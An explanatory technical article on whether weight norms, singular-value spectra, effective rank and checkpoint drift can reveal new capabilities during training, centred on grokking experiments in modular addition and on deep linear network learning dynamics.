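# Detecting new capabilities from a neural network's weights during training: norms, spectra and drift

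## What changes in the weights, and what counts as a new capability

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. At each training step, the network processes some examples, a formula turns its errors into a single number called the loss, and an optimizer shifts every weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss. Engineers save copies of all the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A series of checkpoints records how the network developed.

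A language model may handle subject-verb agreement long before it can add two-digit numbers. Researchers call such separable parts of the training problem subtasks. With enough checkpoints, they can compare the weights before and after the network learned a given subtask. It is harder to tell from the weights alone, while training is still going on, that a new capability has formed or is about to form. This would be useful because behavioural tests find only what somebody thought to test for, whereas any skill the network has must be in its weights. It is difficult because the weights are unlabelled and there can be billions of them.

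### Four measurements on one small matrix

Most of a network's weights are in matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and the network applies many of them in sequence, with simple nonlinear operations in between. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 4.

The weight norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a matrix with entries 3 and 4 has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. Applying the same formula to the entries of all the matrices together gives the norm of the whole network.

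Its singular values are 4 and 3, listed largest first by convention. Any matrix acts as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are the singular values, and the full set of them is the spectrum. The square root of the sum of their squares is again the norm, so the norm measures the total amount of stretching, and the spectrum also shows how that total is divided among directions.

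Effective rank expresses that division as a single number. Ordinary rank counts the nonzero singular values, which is of little use in a trained network because noise keeps nearly all of them slightly above zero. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed a version that need not be a whole number. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives shares of 4/7 and 3/7 here. The entropy of those shares, −Σ p ln p, is 0.683, and the effective rank is e raised to that power, or about 1.98. This means the matrix uses two directions almost equally. Two equal singular values would give exactly 2, and a single nonzero one would give 1.

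Other formulas are also called effective rank. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) uses the squared sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 49/25 = 1.96 for this matrix. The two formulas can give very different results. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, the entropy formula gives 20 and the other gives about 4. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

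Drift, the last of the four, compares two checkpoints by subtracting the earlier matrix from the later one. The norm of the difference is how far the weights moved, and the pattern of its entries shows the direction. The table compares the 3-and-4 matrix, as the earlier checkpoint, with three possible later ones.

| Diagonal entries | Norm | Singular values | Effective rank | Size of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
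| 3, 4 (start) | 5 | 4, 3 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 6, 8 | 10 | 8, 6 | 1.98 | 5 |
| 4, 3 | 5 | 4, 3 | 1.98 | 1.41 |
| 0, 5 | 5 | 5, 0 | 1 | 3.16 |

Doubling the matrix does not change its effective rank. Swapping the two entries changes what the matrix computes, but drift is the only measure that reflects this. In the last row, the matrix no longer passes on one of its inputs, but its norm is the same.

Some changes in these numbers don't come from learning. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, regardless of the examples, so a weight keeps its size only if updates from the loss offset the shrinkage. With the settings of the modular addition experiment described next (a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1), each step removes a thousandth of every weight. Without any updates from the loss, 1,000 steps would reduce the norm of the example matrix from 5 to about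 1.84 and leave its effective rank at 1.98.

### Grokking on modular addition

Researchers studying how weights change when a capability appears want a task where its appearance is easy to see and to separate from other changes. The standard choice is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small, one-layer transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on this task. The input is three symbols: a first number, a second number and an equals sign. The output is one of 113 possible answers. The inputs don't encode the numbers as quantities, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for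 testing.

By about epoch 1,400, the network had memorized its training set. (An epoch is one pass over the training examples, and here also one training step.) It kept failing on unseen questions for thousands more epochs, and nothing in its training accuracy suggested that it had more to learn. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those questions rose to nearly 100%. The network had replaced memorization with a general method, which Nanda and colleagues identified as a form of trigonometry on a circle.

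Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported such late generalization in *Grokking*, and named it grokking. In one of their examples, division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect in under a thousand steps, but accuracy on held-out questions took nearly a million steps to reach that level.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. In one task studied by Power and colleagues, when the network had only 25 to 30% of the data, removing a further 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the gap between training and test performance closes. Weight decay also matters, though its exact role is less settled than summaries of this literature suggest. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization (any device that discourages memorizing), but Power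 and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from algorithmic tasks. So modular addition is more useful as a test of signals than as a model of ordinary training. The network generalizes thousands of steps after it fits the training data, and a signal that can't distinguish the two here is unlikely to do so in a language model that is learning many things at the same time.

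### The date of acquisition depends on the score

To say that a signal came before a capability, we have to decide when the capability appeared. Researchers usually choose a score and a threshold, and define acquisition as the first training step at which performance passes the threshold and stays above it. These choices vary between studies. Power and colleagues recorded when accuracy first reached 99%. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, required 98% for three evaluations in a row, because at high learning rates accuracy can bounce above and below the threshold without settling.

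The choice of score matters even more than the choice of threshold. Suppose the task is to write a five-digit answer, and the probability of getting any one digit right climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. If errors are independent, the probability of getting the whole answer right is the per-digit probability to the fifth power. The network gets 3% of answers right when it gets each digit right half the time, 33% at 80% per digit, and 77% at 95%. Whole-answer accuracy therefore stays low for a long stretch and then rises steeply, passing one half at about step 8,700, while the per-digit probability passes one half at step 5,000. If a weight statistic changes abruptly at step 7,000, that same change is an early warning by about 1,700 steps when the network is scored on whole answers, but 2,000 steps late when it is scored on digits.

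Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this arithmetic explains many of the sudden abilities reported in large language models. On four-digit addition, the accuracy of the GPT-3 family jumped as the models grew, but the improvement was smooth when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same outputs by how many tokens (the units of text a model writes) were wrong. They also found that over 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two scores, exact match with the right answer and all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions. They compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model, but the same reasoning applies when training steps replace model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general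 principle that if a benchmark reports only whether a hidden continuous score exceeds a cut-off, its results can jump while the hidden score moves smoothly.

This does not seem to explain away all sudden jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used intermediate checkpoints, which makes it the closer comparison for training. On two multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain point, including under two continuous scores, one of which was the probability given to the correct choice. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differ only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the results formed separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, even under a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of the answer. Grokking is further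 evidence, since in the division experiment the loss on held-out questions, which is also continuous, rose until about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

Some transitions are abrupt by any reasonable measure, while others appear abrupt only because of a threshold. Even when a transition is real, the choice of threshold changes its date, which is enough to undermine a claim about timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports a striking example from a model with 85 million weights, the second largest of six. An internal signal came before acquisition in 89% of hard cases when accuracy set the date, but in 22% when the log-probability of the right answer did. Billa has a fair reason for preferring accuracy, since the models could answer at most about 15% of questions at the earlier date set by log-probability. But the 89% figure alone makes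 the signal look far more robust than it is.

Even the order in which capabilities appear depends on the definition. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared that order across 36 pairs of models. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the average rank correlation was 0.86, so the models largely agreed. With a threshold of half each model's own best performance, the average fell to 0.53, and one pair hardly agreed at all (0.085).

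### Signals with and without data

The four measurements on the small matrix are weights-only signals, which means they need only checkpoints. A data-dependent signal, such as a gradient, the curvature of the loss, or a statistic of the activations (the intermediate values that the network computes on its way to an answer), also needs inputs to run through the network. The same formula can produce either kind of signal. Effective rank is weights-only when a researcher applies it to a weight matrix, but Billa applied it to a table of activations, which makes it data-dependent.

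Weights-only signals take little compute, and nobody has to guess in advance which capability to test for. However, *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) describes a basic weakness of these signals, which is that they can change when the network's outputs do not. When two consecutive layers are joined by the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying all the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing all the second layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But the first layer's norm and singular values become ten times larger. If that layer were the 3-and-4 matrix, its norm would rise from 5 to 50 without the network learning anything.

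Effective rank is unaffected by this trick because it depends only on ratios between singular values, but measures that ignore overall scale can still mislead. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks on handwritten digits, then reset single layers to their values from before training. For some layers, this barely affected accuracy but moved another such measure, a popular spectral statistic, far outside the range its proponents associate with good training. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer data-dependent measures, at least until better weights-only ones exist.

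That objection is strongest against comparisons between finished networks. Someone monitoring a training run compares a network with its own recent past, and no optimizer arbitrarily multiplies one layer by 10 and divides the next by 10, so a change in the norm has some cause in the training. But the objection still means that we can't conclude from a change in the norm alone that the network can now do something new.

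Signals also differ in when they change. A signal that changes before the network acquires a capability is a precursor, and the number of training steps in between is its lead time. Signals that change with the capability or after it can still confirm that something happened. The order can depend on the task. Xu measured how much of the weights' drift lay along a single direction. That share began to fall before the network generalized on a task of tracking nested brackets, but only afterwards on SCAN, a task of translating commands into sequences of actions. This is a single-author preprint on small networks, but one such reversal is enough to show that a lead on one task does not guarantee a lead on another.

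### What a detector would have to answer

To show that a capability has formed, a signal must change when one arrives and stay steady otherwise, but weight decay alone can change the norm a lot. For identifying which capability has formed, the early evidence is discouraging for signals that use only the weights. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined language models of about a billion weights and tested whether the spectra of attention heads (the components that move information between words) could identify the heads that do induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it. No correlation was stronger than 0.29. The spectra were better at showing that a head had specialized than at showing what it had specialized in.

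The hardest of the three questions may be when the capability will show in behaviour, because a signal can reliably come first without indicating how much later the change will follow. Nanda and colleagues knew which mechanism their network was building and could follow its growth for thousands of epochs before test accuracy moved. However, they built those measures from the finished network, and wrote that they had no general way to predict when the transition would come.

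## Weight norm: what its rise and fall show about generalization

The weight norm is a single number per checkpoint, and unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, it can be computed without knowing the finished mechanism. On modular addition, it rises and then falls during training. In a transformer with the same set-up as Nanda's, Liu and colleagues found that the norm peaked while the network was fitting its training data but failing on unseen data, then dropped below its starting value as the network generalized. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sequence in a smaller network without attention. The norm peaked near step 340, and the network generalized during the long decline that followed, while its representation of the numbers was settling onto a few frequencies.

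*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes why the norm rises. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, by becoming more confident in the right answers. It becomes more confident by producing larger outputs, and larger weights produce larger outputs. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and the norm settles where the two effects balance.

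The fall is harder to explain. It might cause generalization, result from it, or simply happen during the same period, though it looks like a precursor because it begins long before test accuracy rises. The two best-known explanations differ on which of these is true.

### Two explanations of the fall

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues trained networks at different fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and plotted the resulting losses against the norm. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss curve was U-shaped, lowest in a middle range of norms. A network whose norm is above that range can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new examples. Without regularization, its norm stays there because the training loss is almost flat. Weight decay shrinks the norm until it reaches the range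 where the network generalizes.

If the loss contributes almost nothing to the weight updates, the norm falls exponentially as w(t) = w₀e^(−γt), where γ is the rate of shrinkage. It takes ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps to fall from w₀ to a critical norm w_c. If each step removes a thousandth of every weight, a norm twice the critical value takes ln 2/0.001, or about 693 steps, to reach it. With a tenth of the decay, it takes about 6,930 steps.

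Several experiments fit this account. In one, a small network learned to imitate another network of the same shape. When its initial weights were twice the standard size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized slowly with a little, and generalized faster with more. When they were half the standard size, it generalized quickly at every weight decay setting. On modular addition, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. When Liu and colleagues held the transformer's norm at 0.8 of its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose together, with almost no delay between them.

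But shrinkage alone can't explain the length of the delay. Nanda's network took about 8,600 steps to get from memorizing its training set to generalizing. Pure decay at a thousandth per step would have divided the norm by about 5,400 over that many steps, leaving the weights close to zero, so updates from the loss must have offset most of the shrinkage. Liu and colleagues allow for this in a simplified model, in which the norm falls to the edge of the region where training loss is low, and the network then moves slowly along that edge while its representation of the numbers improves. The time spent on the edge is also inversely proportional to weight decay. So although the inverse relationship between delay and weight decay is the theory's best-supported prediction, it does not show that the delay was the time the norm took to fall.

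Varma and colleagues attribute the fall in weight norm to generalization. They suppose that the network can solve the training problem with two mechanisms, or circuits, one that memorizes the examples and one that computes the answer by a general method. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large outputs from a smaller norm, but the network learns it more slowly, so memorization comes first. As the general circuit grows, the loss and weight decay together shift norm to it from the memorizing circuit, and the total norm falls because the general circuit is more efficient.

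To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated the two circuits as fixed lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The general table grew little until step 2,500, then replaced the memorizing one, and the total norm fell. The general table never took over when it was the less efficient of the two, and there was no delay when both tables learned at the same speed.

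A memorizing circuit needs more norm for each extra example and a general one does not, so the theory also predicted a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Nobody had tested this prediction. Varma and colleagues took networks that had grokked and continued training them on datasets well below the critical size. Test accuracy collapsed, which they called ungrokking. Near the critical size, they found networks that generalized late and only partly, in one case to 83%. These results are good evidence that efficiency matters. They also mean that a fall in the norm could result from a change already under way inside the network, so lowering the norm by hand would not necessarily produce that change.

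### Holding the norm at a chosen value

Truong and colleagues controlled the norm directly to test the direction of causation. Their main task was addition modulo 59. The network turned each number into a learned list of 128 values and passed the two lists through one hidden layer of 256 units. They counted the network as having grokked when its test accuracy reached 90%.

In the first experiment, networks trained freely with weight decay of strength 1. As the share of the data used for training varied from 30% to 65%, the weight norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4. For a given task size, its standard deviation was 1 to 2% of its mean. With stronger decay, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the norm at grokking by less than 1%, although the time to grok changed sevenfold.

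Independent work supports the general pattern, though more loosely. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found a spread of 14.5% across five networks of the same width, with one run each. Changing the activation function (the nonlinear operation between layers) affected how quickly the norm fell but not the value at which the network generalized.

These results suggest that grokking occurs at a threshold norm, but that the threshold varies with the weight decay and the modulus. Truong and colleagues found that the norm at grokking fell from about 63 to 55 to 49 as weight decay increased from 0.3 to 1 to 3, and rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97.

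If the threshold were a real requirement, a network kept above it would never generalize. Truong and colleagues waited until the network had memorized its training set, then rescaled all the weights by a single factor after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. They expressed this value as a multiple ρ of 54.6, the norm at which the same network grokked without this rescaling. Runs with different values of ρ shared the same initial weights, data split and early training, and each setting had 16 runs.

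The networks generalized at all four norms in the main experiment. Since the norm was constant from the moment of the clamp, this also shows that it does not have to fall for generalization to happen. What changed was the delay, which over the range from ρ = 0.85 to 1.15 grew roughly as exp(αρ), with α about 7.5. The ratio of the delays at two held norms is therefore

T(ρ₂)/T(ρ₁) = exp(α(ρ₂ − ρ₁)).

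The law predicts that raising ρ from 1.00 to 1.15 multiplies the delay by exp(7.5 × 0.15), or about 3.1, and that raising it from 0.85 to 1.15 multiplies the delay by about 9.5. The measured ratios at the lowest learning rate are 3.3 and 9.0. The table gives the median number of steps to grokking and the law's predictions based on the run at ρ = 1.00.

| ρ | Held norm | Steps, learning rate 0.001 | Predicted with α = 7.5 | Steps, learning rate 0.008 |
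|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 1,320 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | (reference) | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,560 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 38,680 | 16,893 |

The constant rescaling does not itself cause the delay, because the clamp did the same rescaling at ρ = 1.00 and the network grokked at about its normal time. The norm also has to stay high to delay grokking. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then released them, the optimizer restored the norm and the time to grok stayed within about 15% of normal.

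This explains why the delay can depend on the norm so differently in free training. There, doubling the initial norm adds a fixed number of steps, ln 2/γ in the formula of Liu and colleagues, because the norm soon decays. With a clamp it can't decay, and each increase of a tenth of the natural norm roughly doubles the delay. In an earlier report, the same group had concluded that a high norm prevents grokking because they limited runs at ρ = 1.30 to 20,000 steps. With 30,000 steps, most of the runs generalized.

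### Where the delay law stops holding

A sweep over ten closely spaced norms gave an exponent of 7.64 and extended the range where the exponential law holds to ρ = 1.25. Beyond that, the delay grows more slowly than the law predicts. In longer runs at ρ = 1.30, which all finished, the delay was 0.71 of the predicted value for modulus 59 and 0.39 for modulus 41. At the low end, with modulus 31 and ρ = 0.85, the network memorized its training set but did not generalize in the time allowed, perhaps because the norm was too small for the weights to represent the solution.

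The exponent is also less constant than the headline figure suggests. It fell from 7.9 to 7.1 across four moduli from 41 to 71, which Truong and colleagues reasonably attribute to noise between runs. Learning rate seems to matter more. Over the range from 0.85 to 1.15, the exponent calculated from their medians is 7.3 at a learning rate of 0.001, but 8.7 to 9.0 at the three higher rates. The points also fit an exponential less well at the highest rate.

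One of their arguments has a more serious problem. They grant that stronger weight decay would have the same effect as holding the norm low, but they claim that the delay at high norms is different, because no setting of weight decay makes a network grok at norms of 63 to 71. They checked decay strengths from 1 to 8. Yet in their free-training runs, a strength of 0.3 led to grokking at a norm of about 63, the same as in the clamp at 1.15. If the delay is inversely proportional to decay strength in this network, those runs should have taken about 4,077/0.3, or 13,600 steps, close to the 13,426 steps that the clamped runs took. The clamp at 1.15 may therefore be equivalent to weak regularization. The actual times of the 0.3 runs would settle the question.

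Architecture makes a bigger difference than any of this. Most transformers contain normalization layers such as LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the result by its standard deviation. Doubling the weights that feed into it doubles the activations, but the division cancels the change, so the size of those weights has almost no effect on what the network computes. In a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% as the amount of training data changed. Only the norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that turns activations into scores for each answer, remained steady, to within 3 to 5%. The unembedding comes after the last normalization, so its size still affects the outputs. But holding its norm high delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two, and doing the same to earlier matrices had a comparable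 effect.

When Truong and colleagues removed LayerNorm from the same model, the exponential delay returned, with an exponent of about 15. The median time to grok rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15, a 103-fold increase, compared with a 9-fold increase in the simpler network. The theory does not yet predict either exponent.

They also tried sparse parity, in which a few of many input bits determine the answer and the network must learn which ones. Across learning rates, the norm at grokking again varied little, by about 3%, while the time to grokking varied fourfold. However, the norm changed with the amount of training data, and holding it high had the same effect as weakening weight decay. They suggest, but did not test, that parity has many general solutions of different sizes, whereas modular addition has nearly one.

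### Generalization with a rising norm or no weight decay

Other researchers have made networks grok in conditions where a shrinking norm could not be the cause. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to a change in how the network learns, for which the norm is only one of several possible causes. In the lazy regime, a network keeps its initial features nearly fixed and learns only how to combine them, much as a linear model does, while in the rich regime the features change too. A large initial norm prolongs the lazy phase by making the network behave almost linearly, but scaling the network's output can do the same. On this view, weight decay may speed up the transition without being necessary for it. Kumar and colleagues studied the transition mainly in polynomial regression, and their theory does not predict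 how long it will take.

The change is more gradual than a strict version of this story implies. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how well a network's internal representations separate the classes by projecting them at random into fewer and fewer dimensions until the classes overlapped. On test data, about 5 to 50% of the total improvement in separation came before test accuracy started to rise. The features were changing throughout, but more slowly than the final layer was adapting to the training examples.

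Chou and colleagues also re-examined the grokking that Liu and colleagues had induced on images of handwritten digits by making the initial weights several times larger and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The network ended at about 80% test accuracy on a task where a support vector machine, a much older and simpler method, gets close to 98%. Its internal representations became worse before test accuracy rose. With ordinary initial weights and the full data, the delay in generalization vanished. This removes one of the main examples of a norm effect outside arithmetic, or at least makes it an example of how a bad initialization can hold a network back.

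Whether grokking needs weight decay may depend on the kind of task. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), grokking can occur without weight decay in classification, but no case was known in regression, where the network predicts a quantity. An experiment in *Omnigrok* looks like an exception. A network was trained without weight decay to predict a physical property of molecules, starting from weights three times the standard size, and its test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps.

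Cases in which the norm grows are harder for any norm-based account of generalization to explain. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha (2024) reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay and with an increasing norm, and concluded that the norm is correlated with generalization but does not cause it. Truong and colleagues also report that Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, induced grokking with regularizers that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and that the ordinary norm often rose while the network generalized. Notsawo and colleagues also found that extra depth can produce grokking without explicit regularization.

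Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) give the clearest curves in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained a transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then distilled it into a new network learning arithmetic modulo 107, using the first network's output probabilities as targets. The new network generalized without weight decay while its norm rose throughout. It did so even with 20% of the data, too little for it to generalize without distillation.

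Singh and colleagues conclude that a decreasing norm is not fundamental to grokking. They are right that it isn't necessary, but their experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than they imply. They distilled from a network that had already found a general method, and its probabilities contain information that plain answers do not. When they trained without distillation or weight decay, on 30% of the data, the network had not grokked after 15,000 iterations. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that weaker weight decay made grokking take much longer.

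The norm can also fall without showing when a network starts to generalize. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers on handwritten digits, again with enlarged initial weights, here eight times the usual size. Depending on the amount of data, the test accuracy of the deeper networks rose late in a single jump, or in two jumps separated by a plateau. For networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data, the norm curves largely overlapped and were smooth, even at the jumps. A likely reason is that most of the norm is left over from the large initial weights, and weight decay removes it at much the same rate whatever the network is learning. The rank of the activations near the output did mark the transitions, but measuring it requires data.

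### Is the learning rate the real cause?

A smaller norm has a side effect that could explain many of these results. An update of a given size changes the direction of a short weight vector more than that of a long one. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, therefore looked at the effective learning rate, which accounts for the size of the weights. It is the learning rate divided by the norm for optimizers like Adam, which roughly standardize the size of each update, and the learning rate divided by the squared norm for plain gradient descent. Halving the norm doubles the effective rate under Adam and quadruples it under gradient descent. These formulas are exact only when the network's outputs don't depend on the scale of its weights.

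Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 117 and periodically rescaled its weights to their original norm. With a high enough learning rate, it generalized quickly and consistently. Networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do as well. The researchers also trained a version with normalization layers at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 then made the network generalize, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

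This is strong evidence that a low norm is not needed for its own sake, but it does not explain the clamp experiment. In the table above, the network held at 46.4 with a learning rate of 0.001 had an effective rate of 0.001/46.4, or 0.000022. The network held at 71.0 with a learning rate of 0.008 had an effective rate of 0.00011, about five times as high, yet it took eleven times as long to grok. The size of the weights must matter in some other way in that network, perhaps through the size of the outputs.

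A high effective learning rate is also not always enough for generalization. When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm to their transformer and kept its weights at a constant norm, it no longer generalized at all. They traced this to the attention layers, whose inputs were too large for the layers to train well. The network generalized again once they applied weight decay to LayerNorm's adjustable scale factors.

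### How much the delay law reconciles

Truong and colleagues present their law as resolving the dispute over the norm. In their view, the repeatable norm at grokking is just the value the norm has reached in free training by the time the network generalizes. Researchers who compare similar runs see the same value each time and take it for a threshold, while those who alter the conditions see grokking above and below that value and conclude that the norm is irrelevant.

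This explanation works well for small networks trained on modular addition without normalization. It accounts for how a value can recur to within 2% without being required, which neither *Omnigrok* nor its critics had explained.

The law is much less convincing for networks that generalize while their norm grows. It predicts that a higher norm delays generalization, but the networks of Singh and colleagues generalized quickly as their norm climbed. Truong and colleagues reply that the norm controls the timing only where it sets the scale of the network's outputs, and that the counterexamples don't meet this condition. They tested the condition for LayerNorm, and it held. They did not repeat the experiments of Golechha, Notsawo or Singh, so for those cases the condition is still a proposal. Unless someone can check the condition before a run starts, researchers could use it to explain away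 any failure of the law.

The clamp study is also a preprint from a small group, and its networks had only one hidden layer or one attention layer. Manir and Rupa report results that support the claim that the norm is repeatable, but they observed the norm without holding it fixed.

### The same function at different norms

The rescaling trick that Mason-Williams and colleagues describe works for any positive factor a. Take two successive layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a ReLU between them, so that an input x becomes W₂ReLU(W₁x). Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a multiplies its output by a, so if we multiply the first layer by a and the second by 1/a, then

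(W₂/a) ReLU(aW₁x) = (W₂/a) · a · ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x).

Every output stays the same, provided that any constants the first layer adds to its outputs are also multiplied by a. But the combined norm of the two layers becomes √(a²‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²/a²). If each layer starts with a norm of 5, the combined norm is 7.1 for a = 1, 10.3 for a = 2 and 50.0 for a = 10.

Weight decay pushes training to reverse such a rescaling, because it penalises the layers' combined norm. Two layers with norms 10 and 2.5 have a combined norm of 10.3. Rescaling them to 5 and 5 leaves the network's function unchanged but lowers the combined norm to 7.1, a fall of 31%. Some of the fall in a real norm curve could therefore come from layers evening out, without any new skill.

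Scaling all layers up or down together changes the outputs, but not always in a way that matters for capability. Varma and colleagues note that in a ReLU network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c to the power κ. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network, for example, makes its outputs eight times as large. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy is unchanged and only the network's confidence rises. A network's weights can keep growing this way long after it has learned all it will learn about a task.

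The clamp experiment is the opposite case, since the networks there went from memorizing to generalizing at a constant norm.

### Reading a norm curve during training

Someone who has trained similar networks on the same task with the same weight decay can roughly predict the norm at which the next one will generalize, but this is of limited help in predicting when it will happen. In Truong and colleagues' free-training runs, the norm fell only from 55.0 to 54.2 while test accuracy rose from 80 to 95%. The norm at grokking varied by twice that amount between runs with different amounts of data. A network with a norm of 55 could therefore be about to generalize or have just done so.

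A new task or architecture has no reference value for the norm. A peak in the norm then shows that weight decay has begun to outweigh the growth driven by the loss, which in small classification tasks usually means that the network has fitted its training data. The peak does not show that the network will generalize, because that depends partly on whether there are enough examples to make a general method more efficient than memorization, which the total norm does not measure.

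The total weight norm is harder to interpret in large language models, for two reasons. Most of them use normalization layers, which leave much of the total norm with little effect on the outputs, so the norm of the unembedding is a better measure. They also learn many subtasks at once, and the total norm combines the weights behind all of them. If the weights behind one subtask make up 1% of the squared norm and double in size while everything else stays fixed, the total norm rises by only 1.5%, which is no more than the ordinary variation between runs in the clamp study.

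Norms of smaller parts of the network can be more informative. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that on sparse parity, the norms of particular neurons grow before the network groks. It also reports an experiment that controlled the norm to separate its growth from a change in how evenly the spectrum is spread. The change in the spectrum was the more direct cause of the delay in generalization.

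## Why learning a subtask should change the singular values

Learning a new subtask can noticeably change a matrix's singular values while leaving its total norm almost unchanged. Take a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of random weights, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2. Its norm is about 31.62. If training adds one connection of strength 1.5, from a single pattern of inputs to a single pattern of outputs, the norm rises by about 0.1%, to 31.66. But the largest singular value rises to 2.17, which is 8% above the largest from the random weights alone.

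A theory of deep linear networks describes how a connection like this grows during training, and a theorem about random matrices gives how strong the connection must be to become visible. Both rest on strong assumptions.

### Stages without any change in the data

A deep linear network is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but it learns differently, because the update to each layer depends on the weights in the others. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the learning curves for a network of two matrices trained by gradient descent on the squared error.

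Saxe and colleagues first split the task into components. They correlate the inputs with the desired outputs over the training set, which gives a matrix. Each of its singular values s comes with one input pattern and one output pattern, and a large s means the input pattern strongly predicts the output pattern. They assume the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance), so this matrix contains everything the network can learn from.

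Let p be the strength with which the first layer passes on one component, and q the strength in the second layer. The whole network then has strength a = pq on that component, and should reach s. Each layer changes in proportion to the remaining error and to the other layer's strength:

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq), τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If the two layers start equally strong, these combine into

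τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. In between it is fast, which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

To find when the network has half learned the component, set a(t) to s/2. This gives e^(2st/τ) = s/a₀ − 1, and therefore

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

Suppose a task has two components, with strengths 4 and 1, and the network starts with strength a₀ = 0.001 in each. It has learned half of the strong component at τ ln(3,999)/8 ≈ 1.04τ and half of the weak one at τ ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45τ. With a learning rate of 0.001, these times are steps 1,037 and 3,453. The table shows how much of each component the network has learned over time, and the remaining squared error.

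| Time | Component with s = 4 | Component with s = 1 | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 1% | 0.3% | 16.6 |
| 1τ | 43% | 0.7% | 6.2 |
| 1.5τ | 98% | 2% | 0.97 |
| 2τ | 99.95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 0.51 |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 0.002 |

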